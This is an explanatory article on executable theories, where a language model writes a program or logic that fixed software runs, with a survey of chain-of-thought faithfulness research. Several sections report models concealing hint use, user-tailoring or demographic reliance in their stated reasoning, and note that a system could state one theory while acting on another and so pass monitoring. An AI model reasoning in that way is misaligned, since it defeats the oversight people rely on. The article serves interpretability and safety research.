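# Executable theories: hypotheses that make the predictions themselves

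## Stating a hypothesis and computing with it

An executable theory is a hypothesis written in a formal language, such as a programming language or a logic, that a computer can run to get a prediction. Here, "hypothesis" (or "theory") means any statement of how some part of the world works that implies predictions. Scientists have long written simulations of this kind by hand. The newer idea is to have an AI system write them, then run them to get predictions instead of asking the AI to predict directly.

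Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, normally state their hypotheses in ordinary language, and nothing forces the computation behind the answer to follow the statement. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) gives an example. A man has 13 Lego sets and sells some of them at $15 each. With the money he buys eight video games at $20 each, and he has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The model replied with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out in ordinary language before the answer. In the version that the tutorial site Learn Prompting reproduces, the model multiplies 13 by $15 to get $195, works out that the games cost $160, adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200, and concludes, "The answer is 0."

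No step leads from $200 to 0. The zero may come from the model's opening lines, which seem to assume that the man sold all 13 sets, leaving none. If so, the dollar arithmetic played no part in the answer. The zero could also have come from somewhere else, and we can't tell from the text.

Here is the same puzzle as a program:

```
raised = 8 * 20 + 5
sold   = raised / 15
left   = 13 - sold
```

An interpreter, the software that carries out a program line by line, computes 165, then 11, then 2, which is the correct answer. If the model had put its mistaken reasoning into code, the output would have been 200. That looks worse than 0, but anyone could trace it to the line that caused it.

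### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. The usual source for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticized research on explaining language systems for repeatedly conflating the two.

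They illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights words in its input as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers. Yet every highlight would misrepresent how the system decided. So neither helpfulness nor human approval can show that an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

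A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake the explanation beside it for the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in this situation. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys work in which such explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender in predictions about reoffending, college admission and credit.

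Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, because a faithful explanation of a bad computation describes the bad computation. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 1,183 chains of thought from four language models. In 605 cases the experts judged the chain faithful and the answer was right, and in 204 the chain was unfaithful and the answer wrong. Another 185 chains reached the right answer by reasoning that the experts judged unfaithful, and 189 were faithful but reached a wrong answer. On one set of mathematics questions, the more accurate of two models also produced the larger share of unfaithful chains. These counts deserve some caution because the experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning. They relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement of the text.

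A firmer method is to ask the model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as an answer the user seems to favour. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably mattered, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this method with six types of hint, 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 openly available reasoning models, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of grading the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points, but no plausible correction would bring the models with the lowest rates near full disclosure.

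Newer and larger models have the problem too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, by planting a user's political or ethical leanings in the material the model read. Every model was less likely to record its decision to tailor the answer when the leanings appeared in a software tool's output than when they appeared in the user's own message. This gap matters because AI agents get much of their information through tools.

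Safety researchers hope to catch a misbehaving system by reading its reasoning, but this works only if the stated reasoning drives the behaviour. A system that stated one theory of the world and acted on another could pass every review of its statements. This risk motivates interest in designs, such as the Scientist AI proposal, in which the stated theories would make the predictions. Monitoring may not require strict faithfulness, though. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can remain highly informative about misbehaviour even when they are partly unfaithful.

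### Two arrangements

Let x be the question, y the prediction and h the stated hypothesis. A system can answer and explain separately:

y = f(x),  h = g(x)

Here the same neural network may serve as both f and g, but no equation connects h to y. Replacing g with a network that writes better explanations would leave every prediction unchanged.

A chain of thought is a messier case. The model writes h first and can read it while producing the answer, so y = f(x, h), but f may use h a lot or very little. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the written reasoning and one directly from the prompt. It sets three conditions for a faithful chain: the chain should contain enough to determine the answer, the prompt should add almost nothing once the chain is known, and changing the chain should change the answer.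 An ordinary language model has both routes open, so the researchers need indirect measurements to estimate how much information takes each one.

Details of a network's training can determine whether it uses the reasoning it writes down. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks on three-part chains of arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) They corrupted the middle step in a fraction of the training examples, then tested each trained network by replacing the middle expression with a random one. With little corruption, the final number followed the replacement, so the network was computing from its written step. Past a critical level of corruption, the replacement barely affected the final number. The network had learned to work from the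 original expression, though it still wrote the middle step. Both kinds of network laid out their chains in the same way, so a reader could not have told from one consistent chain which kind wrote it. These are toy networks with a single step of reasoning, and large models are surely more mixed.

The alternative is to take the prediction away from the network:

h = g(x),  y = E(h, x)

The network writes the theory h and stops. The executor E, a fixed piece of software, then runs h. In the Lego puzzle, h answers one question and already contains all the numbers it needs, so E does not need x. A theory in the fuller sense is reusable. The network writes it once, from data, and E applies the same h to many queries.

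What E does depends on the language of h. If h is an ordinary program, E is an interpreter that follows its instructions in order.

A logical theory is an unordered set of statements. Its executor is a logic solver, which works out what must follow from the statements or searches for values that make them all true. For the Lego sets, one could write that the number sold times 15 equals 165, that the number sold plus the number left equals 13, and that both are whole numbers. The solver finds the only solution, 11 sold and 2 left, without instructions about which number to compute first.

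A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it defines a probability for each possible output. Suppose the price of a Lego set is unknown, and $11, $15 and $33 seem equally likely. The program picks one of these prices at random and computes the rest. At $11 the man would have had to sell 15 sets, more than he owned, so that price is ruled out. The other two prices leave him with 2 sets or 8, each with probability one half. Computing such probabilities from a theory and the evidence is called inference, and an executor that does this is called an inference engine.

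### The guarantee and its conditions

Given h and the query, nothing else in the network can affect y, which is what researchers mean when they call such a system faithful by construction. Two networks with different weights, training and hidden tendencies will get the same prediction if they write the same h for the same x. (An inference engine that samples randomly may return slightly different numbers on different runs, but that variation comes from the engine.) A sceptic can also edit one line of h and rerun it to see exactly what that line contributed. Wang and colleagues had to run this test statistically on their networks.

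Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation. They argued that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information, so it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. This argument doesn't apply to the step from h to y, because E runs h itself, not an approximation of it. It still applies to the step from x to h, where the network generates h.

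They also warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, were once treated as a built-in explanation, but later tests cast doubt on that. "Faithful by construction" also needs to be verified, and whether it is true depends on how the system is built.

The executor must be the same software for every question, and the network must not be able to influence it. A second language model that reads the program and imitates an interpreter does not qualify, because its own weights would help determine y. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an early system with this problem. One language model selects statements from a supplied text and another draws a conclusion from them, and they repeat these steps until they produce an answer. The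 second model does the executor's job. Creswell and Shanahan therefore say that the chain of reasoning is valid if that model's inferences are logically correct, and they acknowledge that they cannot ensure this.

There must also be no other route to the answer, and the same system guards against this in several ways. The selecting model can only choose statements by number, so it cannot add facts of its own. The concluding model is not given the question, which keeps it from guessing the answer directly. For multiple-choice problems, the step that picks an option is given the last conclusion and the list of options, but not the question. When an executor does the computing, other routes can be harder to notice. If the program crashes and the system lets the network answer instead, the answer and the explanation are again produced separately for those questions. Unless the system reports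 the switch, the user will not know which questions were affected. The same problem arises if a network "tidies up" the executor's output before passing it on.

Finally, the h that people see has to be the h that ran. An English summary of the program is another output of a network, and there is no more reason to think it faithful than a chain of thought. The same is true of the program's comments, which are lines of ordinary language that programmers add for human readers and that the interpreter skips. If the comment "subtract the sets he sold" appeared above a line that adds them, the interpreter would still add them. This matters for Faithful CoT, the method that Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, because its reasoning chains mix ordinary language with code, and the guarantee covers only the code.

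## Translating a question into a program that a solver answers

In Faithful CoT, a language model translates a question into a program, then a solver for that kind of program runs it to get the answer. Lyu and colleagues called this a "faithful-by-construction framework" in the February 2023 version of their paper. One of their examples is the question "Would a pear sink in water?"

The model's prompt contains worked examples that show how to write such programs. It splits the new question in two: what is the density of a pear, and what is the density of water? It answers both in ordinary language and converts the answers into Datalog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The fact about water below comes from Lyu and colleagues, and the other two lines show how the rest could look:

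```
Has_density("pear", 0.6)
Has_density("water", 1)
Sinks(x) :- Has_density(x, d), Has_density("water", w), d > w
```

The densities are in grams per cubic centimetre. In the rule, ":-" means "if", so something sinks if its density d is greater than w, the density of water. To find out whether Sinks("pear") is true, the Datalog interpreter looks for facts that satisfy the rule's conditions. It finds 0.6 for d and 1 for w, but 0.6 is not greater than 1, and there are no other densities to try. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so the answer is no.

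The model has no influence on this second stage. But it supplied the 0.6 from memory, and if it had supplied 1.6 instead, the interpreter would have returned yes.

The model writes more of the theory for some tasks than for others. For arithmetic, it writes a whole Python program. For questions about family relationships, it writes only the facts from a story, for example that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver already has a list of rules, including one that a daughter's son is a grandson, and it applies them until it finds Vincent's relationship to Gabrielle. For a household robot, the model writes only a goal, and software called a planner searches for actions that achieve it. If a user has spilled a coke and asks the robot to throw it away, the planner has the robot find the coke, pick it up, find the trash and put the coke there.

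### Results in 2023

Lyu and colleagues tested Faithful CoT on ten datasets, using OpenAI's code-writing model Codex as the translator. Faithful CoT beat chain of thought on nine of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three datasets with greedy decoding, which means Codex always chose the most probable next piece of text.

| Dataset | Questions | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT |
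|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships in short stories | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Lyu and colleagues blamed the loss on StrategyQA mainly on the scarcity of Datalog in Codex's training data.

To test how much the solver contributed, they also had Codex write the program as before but then give the answer itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points, to far below that of ordinary chain of thought. One likely reason is that the program contains expressions but not their values. For example, the line "raised = 8 * 20 + 5" in the Lego program does not include the result, 165. Without an interpreter, the model has to do all the arithmetic at the end, with no intermediate results to read back.

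### Procedures and descriptions

Two methods from the same period, PAL (Program-aided Language Models) and Program of Thoughts, do not write out subquestions in ordinary language. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) describes both as translating a problem into Python and having the Python interpreter run it. They differ mainly in their prompts. LINC (2023) translates premises and a proposed conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows.

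A step-by-step Python program suits arithmetic, but Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) point out in *LOGIC-LM* that it is awkward for problems people solve by elimination or by working through cases. In their system, Logic-LM, the model only describes the problem and leaves the method to the solver.

Logic-LM has three stages. In problem formulation, a language model translates the text into one of four formal languages. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, it declares a variable for each book, with the positions 1 to 5 as possible values. If the blue book is to the right of the yellow one, it adds the constraint blue_book > yellow_book. In symbolic reasoning, a solver searches for positions that satisfy all the constraints. In result interpretation, the system turns the solver's output into an answer. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as replacing "entailed" with "true". For harder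 cases Logic-LM can use a language model, which could change the answer at this stage too.

Models sometimes write programs that the solver cannot parse. Logic-LM can return such a program to the model with the solver's error message and some examples of common mistakes, repeating this until the program runs or no attempts remain. With GPT-4 as the translator on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, repair raised the share of programs that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%. The accuracy of the programs that ran hardly changed (80.4% before, 79.9% after). The solver can detect malformed formulas but not translation errors such as confusing "below" with "above".

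Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense does not require a correct formulation. If the model gets a constraint backwards, the program still explains the answer, but it no longer describes the user's problem.

Faithfulness requires that the program run, and in Logic-LM it often did not. On AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's first attempts produced a program that ran. For the rest, the system used chain of thought instead. Its overall accuracy of 43.0% therefore combines the solver's answers, which were right 60% of the time, with about twice as many answers from chain of thought. These figures imply that the chain-of-thought answers were right around 35% of the time.

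| System | What the language model writes | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| PAL, Program of Thoughts | A Python program | Python interpreter |
| Faithful CoT | Subquestions in ordinary language, plus Python, Datalog, a planning goal or family relations | An interpreter, a planner or a small engine for family relations |
| LINC | Premises and a conclusion in first-order logic | Theorem prover |
| Logic-LM | Facts and rules, first-order logic, variables with constraints, or a satisfiability problem | Pyke, Prover9, python-constraint or Z3, respectively |

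### Accuracy with newer models

With GPT-4, Logic-LM beat chain of thought on four of five datasets. It led by 11.6 percentage points on ProofWriter, which tests deduction from stated facts and rules, and by 12.4 on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles like the one about books. On PrOntoQA, another deduction test, it scored 83.2%, while chain of thought scored 98.8%.

By 2026 the gains on these tests had almost disappeared. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same three datasets. They allowed one attempt per question, which ruled out repair and the voting used in LINC, where the model translates a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Using a solver changed each model's average accuracy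 across the datasets by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. On LogicalDeduction it made all four models slightly less accurate. There was little room for improvement, since chain of thought scored at least 96.4% in every case.

The solver still did better on longer problems. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated new problems and counted the inference steps each one needed. Chain of thought and the solver performed about equally well on problems of up to five steps. The solver led by 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at ten to thirteen, and 14 points at fourteen to seventeen. It also handled large sets of rules better. From the problems with the fewest rules to those with the most, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 65.1% for chain of thought and from 90.9% to 75.7% for the solver.

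The solver's accuracy fell on long problems because the model made more mistakes in translating them, such as using different names for the same property. The solver's own logic does not get worse with length. The test may have understated the solver's lead over chain of thought. The researchers had discarded any problem where a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which probably removed some problems that chain of thought would have got wrong.

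Problems that need a large search are another likely exception. A ZebraLogic puzzle requires working out from clues who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. Six houses with six features each allow more than 10^17 arrangements. He and Wang found that GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the hard puzzles by chain of thought. After seeing one worked example, it solved 62.1% by stating the clues as constraints in Python and letting a solver search. Chain of thought did better, though, on GSM8K (94.6% to 87.7%) and on EntailmentBank (81.8% to 27.4%), where the model must combine several facts to reach a conclusion. The programs did worse on EntailmentBank partly because they omitted rules that the wording only implied.

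Unlike newer reasoning models, GPT-4o does not write long reasoning before it answers, so the gap on puzzles may have narrowed since. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models only to translate problems of this type, but in 85% of cases the models also did some of the solving in their written reasoning.

One newer comparison seems to contradict the finding that solvers no longer help on the standard tests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* that Logic-LM with GPT-5.4 beat chain of thought on all four datasets they tested, including ProofWriter (95.0% to 87.1%) and LogicalDeduction (88.7% to 76.6%). However, they limited outputs to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model may have had to stop before it finished reasoning. GPT-5, an older model,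 had solved every LogicalDeduction problem by chain of thought in the test by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, so the limit probably explains much of the difference.

The same researchers' system falls back to chain of thought when too much of a translation is malformed, but this fallback can be unreliable. With a small Qwen model on ProofWriter, the solver answered 149 of 158 questions correctly, while the fallback answered 23 of 42 correctly. Questions that are hard to translate also seem harder to answer by other means.

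*SymbolLKG*, by Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), adds a step before the language model writes a program. The model first turns the text into a graph in which each rule and constraint has its own node, linked to whatever it applies to. A search for "Alice" can then find a constraint on her group even if the constraint does not mention her. The model removes the nodes it judges irrelevant, and the system chooses a solver to fit what remains. It uses Z3 when there are many constraints, Prover9 when there are mostly if-then rules, and Pyke for simple questions about relationships. The model then writes the program and has up to three attempts to get it to run.

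SymbolLKG averaged 78.7% on five datasets with Llama 3.3 70B as the translator, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain of thought. But the Logic-LM and chain-of-thought figures are identical to those Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, so the comparison is between different language models as well as different methods. Neither model is a current reasoning model.

A solver can also make up for a weaker translator. In tests by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, nearly matched GPT-5 when all used solvers. Qwen3 did well even at 4 billion parameters, but the DeepSeek-R1 versions with 1.5 and 8 billion failed almost completely because they kept working through the problems in ordinary language.

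### Real and imitated traces

Many users cannot read a program, and a language model's summary of one might not be faithful. Another option is to build the explanation from the execution trace, a record of the steps the software carried out. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a mathematics system that does this.

Moxia has 5,741 routes, each for one form of problem, and it picks a route by matching patterns in the text. Where necessary, a small language model restates the problem in the route's format. For example, one problem is to count the ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are adjacent. The model writes only "CircularNokAdjacent n=7 k=3", and ordinary code does the mathematics. The other four people can sit in 3! = 6 orders, with four gaps between them. The three named people can take separate gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so there are 6 × 24 = 144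 arrangements. The code records these steps, and separate software turns the record into sentences. That software has no access to the problem or to a language model, so it cannot add a step that the code did not record.

The explanation still depends on the code that keeps the record. In Moxia, a programmer can add a derivation to a route without changing the route's answer. The derivation and the answer are separate outputs, so a programming mistake could make them disagree. Such mistakes did occur in the formal theorems that Moxia generates alongside many of its answers. When Bruno first checked all the theorems from a large test, two were false although their answers were correct. One had lost a coefficient. Bruno repaired both, and Moxia now undergoes automatic checks before each release.

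That test used the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. Moxia answered 4,780 of them correctly (95.6%) and gave no answer to the other 220. Ten of the correct answers had no derivation. In seven of these cases, the route's derivation code did not cover the problem, and Moxia reported that the explanation was unavailable. Bruno had designed the routes partly around the test problems, which makes the absence of wrong answers less impressive. On GSM8K, which the routes were not designed for, Moxia answered 1,100 of 1,319 questions and got 84.5% of those right.

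In Program Trace Prompting, by contrast, the language model writes the trace itself and no program runs. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) give the model a few sample traces and descriptions of some functions, including their names, inputs and outputs, but no code for them. To judge whether "Drew Brees went for it on fourth down" is a plausible sentence, the model writes that it is calling a function named sport_for on "Drew Brees", writes what the function returned, and continues this way until it reaches an answer.

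Each line of the result is only the model's prediction of what a program would print, although the result looks like program output and over 99% of the function calls had the correct form. Nothing forces a "returned" value to depend on the stated inputs, or the final answer to depend on the returned values. The network that writes the theory h also acts as the executor E, so the guarantee does not apply.

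Cohen and Cohen checked whether each step depended only on its stated inputs, which is one of the things an interpreter would have guaranteed, and found that most did. They also found traces in which every step looked right but the answer was wrong, apparently because the model had inferred the wrong method from the examples. In a real program, that mistake would be somewhere in the code, but these traces have no underlying code to search.

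A language model imitating a program can supply values for functions that nobody could write in ordinary Python, such as sport_for, which has to recognise any athlete or sporting phrase. Across 23 varied tasks, Program Trace Prompting averaged 86.4%, about the same as chain of thought at 85.5%. On multi-step arithmetic it reached 87.9%, compared with 73.7% for chain of thought, but a Python interpreter would have evaluated the same expressions without error.

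Other methods also use formal notation but leave the final answer to the language model. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, put symbols into the prompt to structure the model's reasoning. MAC-Reasoner, by Lin, Zheng and Chen (2026), runs a solver, then gives a language model information from the run as context for its reasoning. A reader could rerun the solver's program and confirm its output, but would not know how much the model relied on it.

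## Probabilistic programs as uncertain hypotheses

The programs in the last section compute an answer from facts they treat as certain, but many hypotheses are less definite. An engineer may suspect that damp makes a sensor fail more often without knowing which day it will fail, and may also be unsure whether damp matters at all. A probabilistic program represents uncertainty about the day through its random choices. A system can represent uncertainty about the theory by keeping several programs and giving each one a weight.

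Here are two theories of the sensor, where flip(p) comes out true with probability p:

```
theory A:   fails = flip(0.1)

theory B:   if wet:  fails = flip(0.3)
            else:    fails = flip(0.02)
```

Running either program once simulates one day. Each program also implies a probability for any record of failures, which we get by multiplying the probabilities of the random choices that would produce it. This probability, P(D|h), is the likelihood of the data D under the theory h.

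Suppose that failures occurred on 2 of 3 wet days and on none of 7 dry days. The likelihood is 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or about 0.0043, under theory A. Under theory B it is 0.3² × 0.7 × 0.98⁷, or about 0.0547, which is nearly 13 times higher.

But theory B is more complicated, and with enough complications a theory can fit anything. One standard remedy is to give each program a weight of 2^(−length) before looking at the data, with its length measured in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then combines this prior weight with the likelihood:

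P(h|D) ∝ 2^(−length of h) × P(D|h)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. If theory B is 3 bits longer than theory A, its prior weight is one eighth as large.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative prior weight | 1 | 1/8 |
| Likelihood of the ten days | 0.0043 | 0.0547 |
| Prior weight × likelihood | 0.0043 | 0.0068 |
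| Probability given the data | 0.386 | 0.614 |
| Chance of failure on a wet day | 0.1 | 0.3 |

To predict the outcome y of a new case x, we average the theories' predictions, using these probabilities as weights. The result is called the posterior predictive:

P(y|x, D) = Σ P(y|x, h) × P(h|D), summed over all theories h

For a wet day this gives 0.386 × 0.1 + 0.614 × 0.3, or about 22.3%.

This prediction is a weighted average of the 10% given by theory A and the 30% given by theory B. The two programs and their weights account for it completely, and anyone can redo the sum. The whole weighted list is therefore the explanation that is faithful by construction. "The sensor fails more when it is wet" would be a plausible summary, but it leaves out theory A, which lowers the prediction from 30%.

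The list also shows which assumptions matter. The 3 bits depend on the programming language, since a language with a convenient way to refer to wet days would make theory B shorter. If theory B were 6 bits longer, the prediction would be 13.3%.

### Exact and approximate inference

With two theories, a computer can do exact inference by going through every possibility, as we just did. Apart from rounding, the result is what the programs imply. But a program that makes 50 yes-or-no random choices has about a quadrillion possible runs, and a program with an unknown quantity such as a temperature can have infinitely many. Exact inference then needs a mathematical shortcut, which many programs don't have.

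Rejection sampling replaces the full count with simulation. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) describes it for the probabilistic programming language of the same name, which dates from 2008. Church has one operation that runs a program and another, called query, that runs it subject to a condition. For example, a query can sample two coin flips given that at least one came up heads. The simplest version of query uses rejection sampling, running the program repeatedly until the condition is true.

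For the sensor, the sampler picks theory A with probability 8/9 or theory B with probability 1/9, then simulates failures for the ten days. It discards the run if the simulated failures differ from the real record on any day, and keeps about one run in 100. For each run it keeps, the sampler uses that run's theory to simulate a new wet day. The share of these new days with a failure is the estimated probability that the sensor fails on a wet day.

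The surviving runs follow exactly the distribution that the programs and the data imply, so the estimate has random error but no systematic error. For n accepted samples and a true probability p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 accepted samples this is √(0.223 × 0.777/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so about 95% of estimates will fall between 19.7% and 24.9%. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples. A better option here is to average the failure probabilities (0.1 or 0.3) in the surviving runs instead of simulating the new day, which reduces the error to about 0.3 points.

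Rejection sampling stops being workable when there is a lot of data to match. If the record covered 100 days in the same proportions, only about one run in 40 trillion would be accepted. Goodman and colleagues expected the method to be impractical in general, so they also gave Church a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

At each step, MCMC makes a small change to its current state, then keeps or rejects the change according to how probable the new state is compared with the current one. With our two theories, the sampler could propose at each step to switch to the other theory. It always accepts a switch from A to B, because B is more probable, and accepts a switch from B to A with probability 0.386/0.614, or about 0.63. Over a long run, it spends 61.4% of its steps at theory B, which matches B's probability. The sampler needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it never has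 to compute the total over all theories. In Church, the state is the full history of a program's run, and a typical step changes the result of one random choice and recomputes whatever depends on it.

This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so a finite run can still reflect its starting point. If many bad theories separate two groups of good ones, the sampler may spend the whole run in one group. Its samples may then agree closely with each other even though they omit the other group. Successive samples also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 steps usually provide less information than 1,000 independent samples, and the formula above would understate the error.

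These errors come from the executor, and anyone with the programs can check for them by running the sampler longer or from different starting points. Some systems instead train a neural network to approximate the inference, so the predictions again depend on a network as well as on the theory.

### From two programs to thousands

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on the lengths of all the programs that a universal computer can run. It gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce, and more weight to shorter programs. No computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will finish running. Later systems search a limited set of programs or use an approximation.

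Church made it possible to search for programs by inference. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that one Church program could generate other programs at random, and a query could then pick out those that fit the data. At the time, their software was too slow for typical machine-learning problems.

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced Bayesian program learning, which applied the idea to handwritten characters. Each hypothesis is a small program that draws a character stroke by stroke, with random variation. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the system could recognize new examples about as well as people could.

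Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, did the same for tables of data and for measurements over time. Their language for measurements over time has building blocks such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle, random noise and a change point, where one pattern gives way to another. A random grammar that combines these blocks into programs serves as the prior. The sampler repeatedly replaces a random part of a program, then accepts or rejects the change depending on how it affects the fit to the data. Saad and colleagues proved that the sampler converges to the correct distribution over programs as the number of steps grows, but their theorem doesn't establish how many steps are enough.

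One of their examples uses airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960. The system drew 60 programs, and their combined forecasts closely matched later figures that had been withheld from it. Few users would want to read 60 programs, so a short routine counted the building blocks in them. All 60 included noise, 95% had a linear trend, 95% had a cycle and 22% had a change point.

Counts like these are useful when thousands of programs share the weight. The full list is still a faithful explanation, since the prediction is the weighted sum, but it is too long for anyone to understand. If a few programs hold nearly all the weight, a reader can study those and bound what the rest could add. If the weight is spread thinly, even the top program may explain little of the prediction. Counting features then gives a reliable summary, because fixed code computes it from the programs that made the forecast.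 But the counts only show how common a trend is among the programs, not how much it contributed to the forecast for a particular month. With 60 independent programs, sampling error would also give the 22% a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Programs proposed by a language model

Lake, Saad and their colleagues used languages that someone had to design for each kind of data. A language model can instead write programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, and it can roughly estimate which programs are likely.

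*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses both abilities. Its system tries to find a program that a user has in mind but can't write, such as a rule for reformatting a column of names. The language model's probability of writing a program replaces 2^(−length) as the prior. The two priors are closely related. If the model is one eighth as likely to write program B as program A, then B is in effect 3 bits longer. The candidate programs make no random choices, so the likelihood is 1 if a program reproduces every known example and 0 otherwise.

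The system samples programs from the language model, weights them and groups those that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Then it asks the user for the correct output on the input that should narrow down the groups most. It stops when one group has more than half the weight. Suppose the right group starts with a probability of 1/1,024 and no answer to any question asked has a probability above one half. Chan and Cotterell's theorem then guarantees that the system stops within 10 questions. It will have found the right group if no other group started with a higher probability.

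On CodeARC, a test of this task, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, and it needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. The language model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, which was one limit on the method's accuracy. These probabilities help determine the result, so a complete explanation has to list them alongside the programs. The stopping rule also ignores any remaining uncertainty. For the sensor, it would choose theory B, at 61.4% probability, and predict a 30% chance of failure instead of 22.3%.

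*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives the language model a narrower job. The agent, MDA, studies an unfamiliar system by running experiments on it. The language model only proposes the form of each candidate theory, such as an equation with unknown constants for the speed of a chemical reaction. Ordinary numerical software fits the constants, weights the theories, chooses the experiments and makes the predictions. MDA keeps a pool of theories and reuses them, whereas some other systems write a new program for each question.

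MDA weights a theory by how well it predicts the data, averaged over all allowed values of its constants. This automatically penalizes flexible theories, because a theory that could fit many results gives less probability to the ones that occurred. The calculation can be slow, so MDA often uses an approximation called the Bayesian information criterion. This divides the likelihood at the best-fitting constants by √N for each constant, where N is the number of observations. With 25 observations, each extra constant divides a theory's weight by 5, which is equivalent to about 2.3 extra bits of length.

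MDA then looks for the experiment for which its weighted theories' predictions differ most. The predictions of theories A and B differ by 20 percentage points for wet days and 8 points for dry days, so observing a wet day would better distinguish them. When even the best theory fits poorly, MDA prompts the language model for new ones. On the chemistry problems, the prompt also includes the current theories' errors. MDA weights the new theories using all the data so far and drops the weakest theories if the pool is too large.

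### How well the Model Discovery Agent works

The chemistry test, ChemBench, has 57 simulated reactions. The speed of each can depend on seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. MDA received three measurements and chose 22 more. It started with nine textbook laws and up to 12 proposals from the language model. On this test, it made its predictions using only the theory with the most weight, rather than averaging across theories.

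After all 25 measurements, MDA's law met the accuracy standard in 78.4% of 171 runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations, met it in 15.8%. With 15 measurements, a version of MDA limited to the nine textbook laws, without the language model's proposals, met the standard 33 percentage points less often than the full version. In a smaller test on 12 reactions, choosing the experiments instead of running random ones cut the prediction error to about a third.

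The equations that the two systems found after 15 measurements show how differently executable theories can read. For one reaction, MDA recovered the true law, multiplied by a few unnecessary factors, while LLM-AutoSciLab's law raised the temperature to the power 25.8 and multiplied the result by about 10^−69. Both equations faithfully explain their own predictions, but a chemist could learn something only from MDA's. For another reaction, however, only LLM-AutoSciLab's equation met the accuracy standard.

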